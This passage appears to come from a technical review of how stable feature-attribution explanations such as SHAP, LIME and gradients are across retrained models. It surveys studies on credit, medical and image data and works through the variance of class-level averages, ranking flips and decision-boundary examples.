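| Dataset | Accuracy | Different inputs, same model | Same input, different seeds | Same input, one record removed |
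|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 84% | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 82% | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Warfarin (drug dose) | 69% | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Seizure (brain recordings) | 98% | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| German Credit | 73% | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.59 |

German Credit has the lowest correlation between seeds, 0.25, but this still reflects something about the applicant, because explanations of different applicants have almost nothing in common. Seizure has the second lowest, 0.32, which is barely above the baseline. Its five top-ranked features overlapped by 12 percent between seeds, slightly less than the 14 percent for different recordings in one model. An explanation from one of the Seizure networks therefore contains almost no reproducible information about the particular recording.

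Some of the disagreement on German Credit may arise because the networks predict different labels. For 57 percent of the test applicants, at least two of the 24 networks gave different labels, compared with 9 percent on Adult and 6 percent on Seizure. The result would still worry a lender, because two networks shared on average only 1.35 of their top five features, and removing a single applicant from the training data lowered the correlation to 0.59.

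Black and colleagues tested only gradients. Thackshanaramana's 0.55 for SHAP falls within their range, which suggests that the problem is not peculiar to gradients.

#### Changed reasons and reversed signs

In 2022, Brunet and colleagues measured how often switching between equally accurate models would change the reasons given to a customer. They used data on credit card default, serious delinquency (Give Me Some Credit) and car insurance claims. For each dataset, they trained the best configuration 100 times with different seeds. They also searched over logistic regression and two kinds of neural network, varying the hyperparameters, seed and training split, and kept the best 36 of 1,224 models. They used SHAP with 100 reference records to explain the predictions for 1,000 held-out customers.

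| Dataset | Top 3 differ: seed only | Top 3 differ: best models | Sign reversed in top 5: seed only | Sign reversed in top 5: best models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card default | 51% | 79% | 9% | 55% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 36% | 60% | 10% | 29% |
| Car insurance claims | 43% | 77% | 0.6% | 24% |

The top three features count as different if any feature or its sign changes. A reversal means at least one feature in the top five of either explanation raises the predicted risk in one model and lowers it in the other. With a fixed recipe, the top three changed often but reversals were fairly rare. Across recipes, reversals were common, and a customer in the credit card data was more likely than not to get one. For one customer in those data, the models predicted similar risks, but a feature recording past repayments raised the predicted risk in some models and lowered it in others.

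These percentages also depend on the reference. On the credit card data, replacing the 100 reference records with a single average customer raised the share of seed-only comparisons with a different top three features from 51 to 72 percent for the same models.

Later work suggests that customers could see their explanations change more than the table shows, because the table leaves out explainer noise. On Give Me Some Credit, Hwang and colleagues found that this noise was larger than the variation from retraining. A lender that draws a new background sample for each explanation would add that noise to the variation in the table.

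### Images

Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 copies of ResNet18, a standard image network, on photographs from ten classes. Validation accuracy ranged from 87.4 to 89.1 percent. For each image they calculated one signal-to-noise ratio for the whole attribution map, dividing the length of the mean map over models by the length of the map of standard deviations. If the runs are independent, a ratio of $s$ corresponds to a cosine similarity between two runs of roughly

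$$\frac{s^2}{1+s^2}$$

Input gradients had a mean signal-to-noise ratio of 0.59, so the noise was about 70 percent larger than the signal. By the formula, two networks' maps of the same image would have a cosine similarity of about 0.26. The ratio differed between classes but did not correlate with the quality of the prediction, so confident, correct classifications did not have more reproducible maps.

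More elaborate methods did not reliably help. With the same architecture and data, integrated gradients scored 0.70 and LIME 1.00, while SHAP was worst, at 0.39. Only GradCAM computed at the top layer was clearly above 1, at 2.36.

This ranking conflicts with the ECG results, where GradCAM's agreement was the most variable of the 12 methods. The measure may be one reason, because GradCAM normally discards negative values, and maps with only positive values have a high ratio even when they are unrelated. If every pixel took a random value between 0 and 1, the ratio would be 1.73. Pearson correlation, which Arends and colleagues used, removes this advantage by subtracting each map's average. The SmoothGrad results are not comparable either, because Woerl and colleagues applied it to integrated gradients instead of plain gradients. They also treat every method as deterministic, so explainer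 noise may account for part of SHAP's low score.

Woerl and colleagues also tested how much of the noise comes from the initial weights. Giving every network the same initial weights raised the ratio from 0.69 to 0.83. The maps still varied visibly, so other random choices during training, such as the order of the data, must contribute. How much initialisation contributes is less certain, because the ratio for networks with varied initial weights was 0.59 in the main experiment and 0.79 with a different optimiser, a larger difference than the one between fixed and varied weights.

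Black and colleagues' earlier image results fit the idea that a shared starting point makes explanations more consistent. They compared attribution maps using structural similarity, which compares local patterns in two images and equals 1 when they are identical. For small networks trained on pictures of clothing, maps of the same image from different seeds scored 0.25, below the 0.50 for maps of different images from one network. For colorectal cancer tissue images, the corresponding scores were 0.82 and 0.18. The tissue networks all began from weights pretrained on the same large image collection, but the two experiments also differed in architecture and data, so they do not isolate the effect of pretraining.

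#### Deep networks and kernel methods

Watson and colleagues reported in 2022 that explanations were about 33 percent consistent for deep networks and 94 percent consistent for kernel methods, which classify an input by its similarity to training examples. The first figure is for SHAP explanations of a large network that detects fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays, and the second is for a support vector machine, a kernel method, that recognises handwritten digits. Single neural networks scored between 0 and 7 percent on the digits, so the gap is wider when both kinds of model are compared on the same data.

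These percentages are values of the consistency score $C$, not the share of an explanation that stays the same. Converting them back to accuracies shows that the classifier used to tell two models' explanations apart was right about 83 percent of the time for the chest X-ray networks, at least 97 percent for single networks on digits, and 53 percent for the support vector machine.

Watson and colleagues attribute the contrast to the randomness of neural network training. A support vector machine's training problem has no inferior local optima, so changing the seed or data order has little effect. Thackshanaramana's results for linear models, which share this property, are consistent with this explanation.

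### What predicts agreement

Model class most consistently predicts how much explanations vary between training runs. On the same data, explanations of linear models and support vector machines vary less than those of neural networks, and explanations of tree ensembles usually do too. Explanations of neural networks appear to be more similar when the networks start from the same weights, though the direct evidence is one experiment on images.

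The explanation method can matter as much as the model, as the gap between 0.29 and 0.82 on ECGs shows. But no ranking of methods has held across different kinds of data, so a developer cannot use scores on photographs to choose a method for an ECG model.

Accuracy doesn't reliably predict agreement across tasks. The Seizure networks were 98 percent accurate and had a correlation between seeds of 0.32, while the Warfarin networks were 69 percent accurate and reached 0.72. On ECGs, Arends and colleagues found similar agreement for diagnoses that the networks detected more and less precisely. Agreement may depend more on whether a few features identify the class, as the name John did. The Seizure features are 178 successive readings from a brain recording, and no single reading has a fixed meaning. The German Credit networks had a different disadvantage, which was that they had only 700 training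 records. Black and colleagues also used deeper networks for Seizure and German Credit than for the other three datasets, so depth may explain some of the difference.

An uncertain prediction is not a reliable sign of an unstable explanation, so a lender can't count on uncertainty to flag unstable explanations without retraining models. Brunet and colleagues compared how much the models disagreed about a customer's risk with how well their top five features agreed. On the credit card and insurance data, the correlation was between −0.17 and 0.23, depending on the setup. On Give Me Some Credit it was between −0.34 and −0.58, so disagreement about risk gave some warning of unstable explanations there. Hwang and colleagues found a similarly mixed pattern for explainer noise. Uncertain predictions generally had less stable explanations, but on Give Me Some Credit the explanations of confident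 predictions were sometimes less stable.

### What local measurements leave open

The ECG, text, table and image studies above compare explanations of one input at a time and then average the agreement scores. The figures of 0.54 to 0.62 for the nine ECG diagnoses are averages of these local scores rather than measures of class-level reproducibility, so they cannot show whether class-level attributions reproduce better.

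*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) compares a fine and a coarse level of explanation, but its coarse level groups features together instead of averaging over inputs. The paper explains neural networks that plan delivery routes by choosing which stop, or node, to visit next. Across four seeds, the most important node was the same in about half of the comparisons. The most important family of features was the same in 63 to 99 percent, depending on the network and on how it handled the problem's constraints. This shows that a coarser explanation can reproduce better, although agreement by chance is also more likely when there are fewer options.

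Global rankings can be less stable than local ones. Caraker and colleagues argue that local measurements are not needed to know which level is less stable, because local rankings must on average be at least as unstable as global ones. This reasoning holds for variances, since the variance of an average cannot exceed the average of the variances, but not for rankings. Suppose one feature scores 1.0 and another 0.2 for half of all applicants, and the reverse for the other half. Both features have a global attribution of 0.6, so a tiny change in the model can swap their global ranks while every applicant's own ranking stays the same.

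## Why averaging over many inputs removes part of the variation, and when it does not

In each training run, the attribution at an input deviates from its average over all runs. Averaging over a class mostly cancels the deviations that differ from input to input, but not those that point in the same direction at many inputs. Averaging also changes the attributions themselves, which can make a class-level sign or a global ranking less stable than the local signs or rankings it is computed from.

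### The variance of a class average

Take one feature and a class of $n$ inputs, and let $e_i$ be a run's error at input $i$, meaning its deviation from the average attribution there. Suppose that the error has variance $v$ over runs at every input, and that the errors at two different inputs have correlation $c$ on average. The error of the class-level attribution is the mean of the $e_i$. Its variance is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by $n^2$:

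$$\mathrm{Var}\Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i\Bigr) = \frac{1}{n^2}\Bigl(\sum_i \mathrm{Var}(e_i) + \sum_{i \ne k}\mathrm{Cov}(e_i, e_k)\Bigr) = \frac{nv + n(n-1)cv}{n^2} = \frac{v}{n}\bigl(1 + (n-1)c\bigr)$$

If the variance differs between inputs, the formula still holds with $v$ as the average variance and $cv$ as the average covariance. The same expression can be written as

$$cv + \frac{(1-c)\,v}{n}$$

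Only the second term shrinks as the class grows, because the first comes from the shared error, the part of a run's deviation that is common to many inputs.

Suppose a feature has a mean attribution of 0.5 at every input, with $v = 1$, $n = 100$ and $c = 0.1$. At a single input the standard deviation is 1, so if the errors are normally distributed, the attribution has the wrong sign in 31 percent of runs. The class-level attribution has variance $0.01 \times 10.9 = 0.109$ and standard deviation 0.33, so its sign is wrong in about 6.5 percent of runs. Two runs would give opposite signs 43 percent of the time for one input and 12 percent of the time for the class.

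Explaining more inputs would barely help. Even with a million, the standard deviation of the average would be just above $\sqrt{0.1} \approx 0.32$, and the chance of the wrong sign would be 5.7 percent. Averaging over the 100 inputs reduces the variance about as much as averaging over nine inputs with independent errors, and no number of inputs can reduce it more than $1/c = 10$ independent ones would.

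The result is very sensitive to $c$:

| Correlation of errors, $c$ | Standard deviation of the average of 100 inputs | Chance of the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | under 0.001% |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.02% |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 6.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 24% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 31% |

A correlation of 0.01 between any two applicants' errors would be almost impossible to see in a scatter plot, but it roughly doubles the variance of an average over 100 applicants.

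A developer can estimate $c$ from the models already trained to measure reproducibility. If $R$ is the variance of the class-level attribution over runs divided by the average variance of the local attributions, then $c = (nR - 1)/(n - 1)$. In the example, $R = 0.109$, which recovers $c = 0.1$. The estimate needs a reasonable number of runs, because ten runs determine a standard deviation only to within about a quarter of its value, however many inputs each run includes.

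### When the signal shrinks too

For a linear model, the input gradient is the vector of weights, so if a training run overestimates a weight, the gradient has the same error at every input. In this case $c = 1$, and averaging over inputs removes none of the variation between runs.

A lender that uses logistic regression gets no more reliable signs from class-level SHAP values than from local ones, if the features are independent and the background data stay fixed. Each SHAP value in a linear model is then the feature's weight times the feature's distance from its average, so an overestimated weight pushes the attributions of above-average and below-average applicants in opposite directions. In a class that contains both, these errors partly cancel, but the attributions cancel in the same proportion. Any nonzero attribution, whether for a single applicant or a class average, therefore has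 the same signal-to-noise ratio, which is the mean weight over runs divided by the weight's standard deviation.

Averaging helps more when a model is flexible enough to make errors specific to one input, for example because the decision boundary bends differently near one applicant in each run. Even then, averaging can shrink the attribution more than the error. The three defaulters described earlier had attributions of +2.0, −2.0 and +0.3 to the age of their credit file. If these are the means over runs and each has an independent error with standard deviation 0.5, the signs for the first two applicants are each wrong in about one run in 30,000. Averaging the three cuts the variance by two thirds, which lowers the standard deviation to 0.29. But the two large attributions cancel, so the class-level attribution is only 0.1 and its sign is wrong in 36 percent of runs.

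### From variances to rankings

Averaging can never increase the variance above the average local variance. In any one run, the square of the mean error cannot exceed the mean of the squared errors, because the difference between them is the variance of the errors across inputs:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i^2 - \Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i e_i\Bigr)^2 \ge 0$$

Averaging over runs turns the first term into the average local variance and the second into the variance of the class-level attribution. The two are equal only if, within each run, the error is the same at every input. The proof does not require the errors to be independent, normal or equally large, but it does require the same inputs in every run.

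The result also holds for global attributions. The same proof, applied to absolute values, shows that the variance of the global attribution is at most the average variance of $|a_j(x)|$. This is no larger than the average variance of $a_j(x)$, because taking absolute values leaves the mean square unchanged and cannot bring the mean closer to zero.

Caraker and colleagues derive the same inequality to support their claim that local rankings are on average at least as unstable as global ones. They assume that the randomness of the model and the variation between inputs are approximately independent, an assumption the direct proof does not need. They connect variances to rankings through the flip rate of two features, which depends on $\sigma/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between their mean attributions and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the difference. They argue that averaging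 over inputs reduces $\sigma$ "without changing $\Delta$".

This step fails because averaging does change $\Delta$. In the earlier example of two features that each lead for half of the applicants, the gaps cancel. Larger gaps make the contrast between the two levels extreme:

| | Feature $j$ | Feature $k$ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the inputs | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| The other half | 0 | 2 | −2 |
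| Global attribution | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If every score in every run has an independent error with standard deviation 0.2, the chance that a run reverses the order of $j$ and $k$ at any one input is less than one in a billion. The global attributions are tied apart from the errors, so half of all runs rank $j$ first and half rank $k$ first. Explaining more inputs makes the global scores more precise, but the flip rate stays at 50 percent because the scores without errors are equal.

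A near tie can have the same effect. If $j$ leads at 51 percent of inputs, the global gap is 0.04. A shared error that gives the difference a standard deviation of 0.1 would reverse the global ranking in 34 percent of runs, although the gap at every input is still 2. A credit model could behave this way if the length of the credit file determined the score for new borrowers and the use of existing credit determined it for everyone else.

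Caraker and colleagues' conclusion does hold under stricter conditions. Suppose that $j$ leads at every input, no score changes sign, and the errors are normal and equally large. Because $\Phi(-x)$ is convex for positive $x$, the local flip rates average at least the flip rate for an input with the average gap. The global ranking has that same average gap and no more noise, so it flips no more often than the local rankings do on average.

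Without such conditions, an unstable global ranking is weak evidence about individual explanations. Caraker and colleagues recommend testing global rankings as a conservative screen for local instability, but in the table's example this test would flag a pair as unstable even though every applicant's explanation is stable. A measure such as Conti and colleagues' separability, which accounts for both the gap between two features and the spread of their scores, would give the right answer at each level, but only if it is calculated separately for individual inputs and for the averages.

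### Correlated features

Correlated features can combine a large shared error with a small gap. The earlier linear example showed that moving weight from one correlated feature to another barely raises the loss. In that direction the loss has curvature $(1-\rho)/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is now the variance of the noise in the outcome, so a correlation of 0.95 makes it 20 times flatter than no correlation. Training data then say little about how to divide the weight. For any unbiased estimate from $n_{\text{train}}$ records,

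$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat w_1 - \hat w_2) \ge \frac{2\sigma^2}{n_{\text{train}}\,(1-\rho)}$$

With 1,000 records and $\sigma = 1$, the standard deviation of the difference is at least 0.04 for uncorrelated features, 0.20 for a correlation of 0.95 and 0.45 for a correlation of 0.99. Training on more records would reduce this error, but explaining more applicants would not, because every explanation from a run uses the same estimated weights.

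Caraker and colleagues extend the argument to other models with a smooth loss. Suppose that two features have equal positive weights at the minimum, and let $\lambda$ be the curvature in the direction that trades one weight for the other. Moving a distance $\delta$ that way raises the loss by $\lambda\delta^2/2$ plus a third-order remainder. If the tolerance $\varepsilon$ is small enough, a step of $\delta = \sqrt{\varepsilon/\lambda}$ raises the loss by $\varepsilon/2$ plus a remainder of at most $\varepsilon/2$. Steps of this size in opposite directions therefore give two models within the tolerance, one in which the first feature ranks higher and one in which the second does. The proof covers attributions that rise with the weights, and Caraker and colleagues describe its extension to very wide neural networks as a conjecture.

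#### The impossibility theorem

*The Attribution Impossibility* proves that if two models order a pair of features differently, no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts $j$ above $k$ whenever the model's attribution to $j$ is larger. It is stable if it is the same for every model, and complete if it ranks every pair of features.

To prove this, let model $f$ give $j$ the larger attribution and model $g$ give $k$ the larger one. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say $j$. If the ranking is stable, it also puts $j$ first for $g$. This contradicts faithfulness to $g$, which requires $k$ to be first. If the ranking puts $k$ first instead, the same argument works with $f$.

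Caraker and colleagues have checked the theorem in Lean, a language for machine-verified proofs, so it is certainly correct. However, it only means that one ranking cannot match two models whose feature rankings differ. It applies equally to local and global rankings, and it does not establish how often models differ, since one differing model in a thousand satisfies the premise. To avoid this conflict, Caraker and colleagues prefer to give up completeness and report ties.

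The frequency comes from a separate symmetry argument. If swapping two features would leave the distribution of the data unchanged, and the training algorithm treats all columns alike, then both orders of the two features are equally likely, each with probability one half if ties never occur. This probability is over both data samples and seeds. When every run uses the same records, chance differences between the two columns can make one order more likely.

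The paper's own experiments contradict the abstract's stronger claim that ranking any collinear pair "reduces to a coin flip". In the breast cancer data, the largest perimeter and the largest area of the cell nuclei have a correlation of 0.98 and a flip rate of 48 percent. Mean area and mean concave points have a correlation of 0.82 but a flip rate of only 2 percent, because one is clearly more important. In data on 32,581 Lending Club loans, none of three correlated pairs was unstable. There, the borrower's age and the length of the credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed three times as much. A ranking is unstable when the features are both correlated and similarly important.

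#### How boosting and random forests divide the credit

In boosted trees, the order of training can turn a near-tie between two features into a large difference. Each tree fits what the previous trees left unexplained. If the first tree splits on one of two correlated features, it also uses up much of the other feature's information before later trees are trained. Under simplifying assumptions, Caraker and colleagues calculate that the first feature gets $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times as much credit as the second, or about ten times as much at a correlation of 0.95. They measured much smaller ratios in the number of splits, about 2.2 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees of depth three, and they treat the formula as an order-of-magnitude guide. The advantage is a property of the whole model, so it tends to appear across many inputs.

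A random forest trains its trees independently, so different trees can rely on different features, and the ratio of the features' credit approaches 1 as the forest grows. This does not stabilise the ranking of two features that really are interchangeable, because their scores end up so close that small errors decide the order.

#### How common the problem is

To find out how often this happens, Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets. For each, they trained 20 boosted-tree models with different seeds and calculated global SHAP attributions on the same evaluation records. They counted a dataset as affected if at least one pair of features with an absolute correlation above 0.5 had a flip rate above 10 percent. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68 percent) were affected, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 56 to 77 percent. They also tried other tree depths and learning rates on eight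 of the datasets, and four to six of these were affected, depending on the settings.

| Number of features | Affected datasets |
|---|---|
| Under 20 | 12 of 34 |
| 20 to 99 | 27 of 29 |
| 100 or more | 13 of 14 |

Part of the increase with the number of features comes from the criterion, since one unstable pair is enough to meet it and datasets with more features have far more pairs. The unstable pair may also consist of two features that hardly matter. The survey is therefore good evidence that some part of the global ranking is unstable in most datasets of this kind, but it does not show that the most important feature changes in 68 percent of them.

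Caraker and colleagues call the 68 percent a conservative lower bound because, they say, 20 runs often miss a flip rate just above the threshold. A pair counts as unstable only if it is out of order in at least three of the 20 runs, which happens 32 percent of the time if its true flip rate is 10 percent and 60 percent of the time if it is 15 percent. This is probably why the paper gives the survey's statistical power as 32 percent in one place and 60 percent in another. But there are also errors in the other direction. A pair with a true flip rate of 5 percent counts as unstable 7.5 percent of the time, so a dataset with ten independent pairs like this would be counted as affected 54 percent of the time. The true share could therefore be below 68 percent.

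Permutation importance, which scores a feature by shuffling its values and measuring how much worse the model performs, has the same problem as SHAP. On the breast cancer data, 91 percent of feature pairs had a flip rate above 10 percent with permutation importance, compared with 41 percent with SHAP. The correlation of 0.46 between the two sets of flip rates is evidence that the methods are unstable on the same pairs. The overlap is weaker evidence, because although 175 of the 180 pairs that were unstable with SHAP were also unstable with permutation importance, so were 91 percent of all pairs.

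Attributions for other model types can reproduce less well than those for boosted trees. For the neural network in their freight study, Balfaqih and Arief found a mean Jaccard index of 0.38 between the five globally top-ranked features of two training runs, so the two lists shared fewer than three features on average. For the two tree ensembles, the index was 0.80 and 0.76. These global attributions already average over many shipments, so the remaining disagreement must come from an error shared across shipments or from small gaps between the features' attributions.

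Correlated features also affect individual explanations. Caraker and colleagues simulated a lender with five income features, such as salary and bonus, with correlations of 0.7, and three unrelated features. They trained 25 boosted-tree models on 10,000 applications. For 43 percent of the 6,602 denied applicants, the top reason for denial depended on the model. The most common swap was between salary and bonus, which an applicant might hardly notice. Caraker and colleagues did not report how often the global top feature changed in this simulation, so the result does not show whether individual or global explanations were less stable.

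### Experiments at both levels

The following studies of feature attributions come closest to the comparison of levels described earlier, but each one leaves out retraining, covers only one of the two levels, or does not report comparable scores.

Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, trained 100 networks on each of three tabular datasets and 20 on a set of news texts. Within each dataset, the networks differed only in their initial weights. The networks they kept had accuracies within 5 percent of the best and gave nearly identical outputs. For every pair of networks, they calculated the distance between the two explanations of each input and averaged it over the inputs. The top-ranked features differed substantially in nearly all cases.

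Differences between two models that vary in direction across inputs can cancel if the attributions are averaged before the distance is computed, but not if the distances themselves are averaged, because distances are never negative. If one model scores a feature 1 higher than the other on half of the inputs and 1 lower on the rest, the average distance is 1, although the class-level attributions are identical. Müller and colleagues suggest that an average over many inputs detects a difference only if two models consistently behave differently, but they average distances, so their results, like the ECG averages, measure local reproducibility.

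Zhao, Shao and Asmann (2022), in *Assessment and Optimization of Explainable Machine Learning Models Applied to Transcriptomic Data*, trained networks to recognise 82 types of normal and cancerous tissue from the activity of 19,241 genes. Typical accuracy was above 97 percent, but the gene scores for a sample agreed poorly between five models with slightly different hyperparameters. The scores agreed much better after averaging over repeated explanations and over models. The study did not average over samples of the same tissue, so the improvement does not show that class-level attributions reproduce better.

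The study also mixes the effect of retraining with explainer noise. Zhao and colleagues left dropout on while calculating the explanations, so even plain gradients varied between repeated explanations of the same model. For the simpler of their two network types, these repeated explanations agreed about as poorly as explanations of different models. The researchers suggest that correlated genes cause some of the disagreement, because a model may rely on only one of two such genes or partly on each.

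*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations for Attribution* (2025) tests a method that detects when an image model relies on an incidental cue by turning attribution maps into correlations over a whole dataset. When the researchers retrained two kinds of image network with different seeds, two of the three types of correlation remained highly stable and the third was slightly less so. The stability analysis assumes that individual maps vary between seeds but does not measure by how much. A correlation between models also differs from an average attribution.

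*A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security* (2025) reports that local explanations were more stable than global ones, the opposite of the usual pattern. On one network-traffic dataset, the global stability score was 0.65 for layer-wise relevance propagation and 0.55 for integrated gradients. But the researchers ran each explanation method three times without retraining the model. They attribute the difference to the samples, since a local explanation always concerns the same record, while a collection of records is more likely to differ by chance. If the records did change between runs, the lower global score reflects different inputs.

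*Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge et al., 2023) covers both the local and the global level with the same sets of models. It looks for statements about feature attributions that hold across the well-performing models, and arranges these in a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs of features unranked. The method extracts consistent interpretations at both levels for additive models, kernel ridge regression and random forests. The number of pairs left unranked at each level would be a useful measure of the gap between the levels. In the example where $j$ and $k$ each lead on half of the inputs, a small enough error would leave the pair ranked at every input but unranked globally.

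These studies do not give a general figure for the difference in reproducibility between individual and class-level feature attributions. According to the variance formula, averaging brings no improvement in a linear model and a large improvement when errors are mostly specific to each input. For feature rankings, class-level results can even reproduce less well than individual ones.

Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *From Behavior to Provenance*, measured reproducibility at both levels for a related problem, training-data attribution, which scores training examples instead of input features. They pretrained a model for tabular data on 5,000 synthetic tasks and recorded how each task had been generated, for instance whether it had missing values or a misleading shortcut. They then compared the scores of individual tasks between runs, and did the same for the signed average score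 of all tasks with a given property, which has the same form as a class-level attribution. The mean Spearman correlation was 0.82 for individual tasks and 0.86 for the averages.

| Attribution method | Individual tasks | Group averages |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| TracIn | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| TRAK | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Representation similarity | 0.70 | 0.72 |

The averages agreed better with all four methods, but only by 0.02 to 0.06. If the errors for individual tasks had been independent, averaging over hundreds of tasks would have removed nearly all of the error. The small improvement suggests either that much of the error was shared across tasks, or that the group averages were so close together that small errors could still change their order. The variances of the individual and average scores could separate these two explanations, but Bouadi and colleagues report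 only rank correlations.

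## How the shape of the decision boundary changes an individual explanation

The training loss depends only on the logit at each record, so the labels constrain which side of the decision boundary a record lies on much more than how quickly the logit changes near that record. Two training runs can therefore produce models that give almost all the same labels but whose logits rise in different directions at the same input.

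### Two models with opposite ripples

Suppose that the correct label depends only on whether $x_2$ is above zero, and that two training runs produce these logits:

$$f_1(x) = x_2 - 0.1\sin(10x_1), \qquad f_2(x) = x_2 + 0.1\sin(10x_1)$$

Let $x_2$ be uniform between −1 and 1, and let $x_1$ be independent of $x_2$ and uniform over a whole number of periods of the sine. Each boundary is a wavy line around $x_2 = 0$, and the two are mirror images.

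The models assign different labels when $|x_2| < 0.1\,|\sin(10x_1)|$. At a given $x_1$, this happens for a fraction $0.1\,|\sin(10x_1)|$ of inputs. The average of $|\sin|$ is $2/\pi \approx 0.64$, so the labels differ on about 6.4 percent of all inputs. Exactly one model is wrong on each of these inputs, and the errors split evenly, so both models have an accuracy of about 96.8 percent.

Their gradients are $(-\cos(10x_1),\ 1)$ and $(\cos(10x_1),\ 1)$. At $x_1 = 0$ these are $(-1, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$, which are perpendicular, even though the two models give the same logit there and their boundaries pass through the same point. The attribution to feature 1 has opposite signs in the two models except at isolated values of $x_1$, where it is zero.

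The differences between the two models' individual attributions disappear when the attributions are averaged. The cosine averages to zero over a whole period, so the class-level attribution is $(0, 1)$ in both models. The global attribution, which is the mean absolute value, is 0.64 for feature 1 and 1 for feature 2 in both models. The cosine similarity between the two models' attributions averages 0.41 for single inputs, but it is 1 for the class-level and global attributions.

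Averaging works here because each class spans many ripples. If $x_1$ varied only between −0.1 and 0.1, the class-level attributions would be $(-0.84, 1)$ and $(0.84, 1)$, with a cosine similarity of 0.17, because most of the error would be shared across examples and would not average out.

Making the ripples ten times smaller and ten times more frequent changes the second term to $0.01\sin(100x_1)$. The models then disagree on only 0.64 percent of inputs and their accuracy rises to 99.7 percent, but the gradients at $x_1 = 0$ are still $(-1, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$. In general, a ripple $A\sin(kx_1)$ makes the models disagree on a share $2A/\pi$ of inputs and has a maximum slope of $Ak$. For any finite test set, some ripple is small enough that both models classify every record correctly while their gradients at $x_1 = 0$ stay at right angles.

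Measures of boundary variation based only on labels miss this difference. *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (2022) defines boundary variability as the probability that two training runs give a random input different labels. By that measure, boundaries with the smaller ripples are almost the same.

### What gradients, LIME and SHAP pick up

At a point on the decision boundary, a nonzero gradient of the logit lies along the boundary normal, the direction perpendicular to the boundary, because moving along the boundary doesn't change the logit. At an input away from the boundary, the gradient is perpendicular to the set of inputs with the same logit as that input, and this set can have a different shape from the boundary.

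LIME fits a line over a neighbourhood instead of taking the slope at a point. For tabular data, it perturbs the features with Gaussian noise. If the perturbed inputs, once weighted, follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$ around the original input, the fitted slope equals the average gradient over that neighbourhood. SmoothGrad computes the same average when its noise has the same standard deviation. At $x_1 = 0$, the averaging multiplies the slope of the ripple by $e^{-(ks)^2/2}$, so a ripple that is narrow compared with the neighbourhood barely affects the fitted slope.

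Each ripple model is a sum of one term per feature, so the SHAP value of feature 1 is that feature's term minus its average, or $\mp A\sin(kx_1)$. This value depends on the height of the ripple, not its slope. The table gives the size of the SHAP value, which has opposite signs in the two models.

| Attribution to feature 1 | Ripple $0.1\sin(10x_1)$ | Ripple $0.01\sin(100x_1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient at $x_1 = 0$ | 1 | 1 |
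| LIME at $x_1 = 0$, $s = 0.05$ | 0.88 | under 0.00001 |
| LIME at $x_1 = 0$, $s = 0.2$ | 0.14 | 0 |
| SHAP, largest value at any input | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The models' gradients and their SHAP values also differ most in different places. At $x_1 = 0$ the gradients are furthest apart, but both SHAP values for feature 1 are zero. At the crest of a ripple the gradients are identical and the SHAP values are furthest apart.

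SHAP is less sensitive to ripples than gradients are because each SHAP value is a weighted average of differences between two outputs. If two models' outputs differ by at most $\delta$ at every input that SHAP evaluates, each SHAP value differs by at most $2\delta$. Gradients have no such bound. Small ripples therefore cannot explain the changes in SHAP explanations that Brunet and colleagues measured on credit data, and where two of their models gave clearly different SHAP values, the models' outputs must have differed clearly at some of the inputs that SHAP evaluated.

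### Identical labels and unrelated gradients

The ripple models disagree on a few labels, but Black and colleagues prove that gradients can differ even between classifiers that agree on every label. For any two-class classifier, any unrelated function $g$ that is continuous, bounded and piecewise differentiable, and any distance $\epsilon$, there is a second classifier that gives every input the same label as the first. Its gradient matches that of $g$ at every input more than $\epsilon/2$ from the decision boundary.

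The proof constructs the second classifier from $g$:

1. Divide the inputs into connected regions that share a label.
2. In each positive region, add a constant to $g$ so that it never falls below a small positive number $c$. In each negative region, subtract a constant so that it never rises above $-c$. The output now has the correct sign everywhere, and the constants leave the gradient unchanged.
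3. This leaves a jump at the boundary. Within $\epsilon/2$ of the boundary, multiply the output by $2d(x)/\epsilon$, where $d(x)$ is the distance to the boundary. The output then falls to zero at the boundary from both sides, so the jump disappears and the signs stay the same.

For example, let both features lie between −1 and 1, and let the first classifier have the logit $x_2$. With $g = x_1$ and $c = 0.1$, the second classifier has the logit $x_1 + 1.1$ when $x_2$ is positive and $x_1 - 1.1$ when it is negative. The first classifier's gradient is $(0, 1)$ and the second's is $(1, 0)$, so each attributes the prediction entirely to a different feature. If $\epsilon = 0.02$ and $x_2$ is uniform, only 1 percent of inputs are close enough to the boundary to be exceptions.

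On the boundary, the second classifier's gradient points along $x_2$, like the first one's, but is between 10 and 210 times as long. The labels determine where the boundary is and therefore the direction of its normal, but they don't determine the gradient's length or, away from the boundary, its direction.

The theorem is about gradients, and SHAP behaves differently in this example. With independent, uniform features and a very thin strip around the boundary, the SHAP values are $(0, x_2)$ for the first classifier and about $(x_1, \pm 1.1)$ for the second. Feature 1 receives more credit in the second, but feature 2 still ranks first in both because moving $x_2$ across the boundary changes the output a lot. If SHAP explained the predicted label instead of the logit, the two explanations would be identical.

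The theorem shows that such a classifier exists, but it doesn't show that training would find it. Networks trained with different seeds usually have related gradients, as on four of Black and colleagues' five tabular datasets. Agreement on labels alone does not guarantee this similarity, so it comes from the data, the architecture and the training algorithm.

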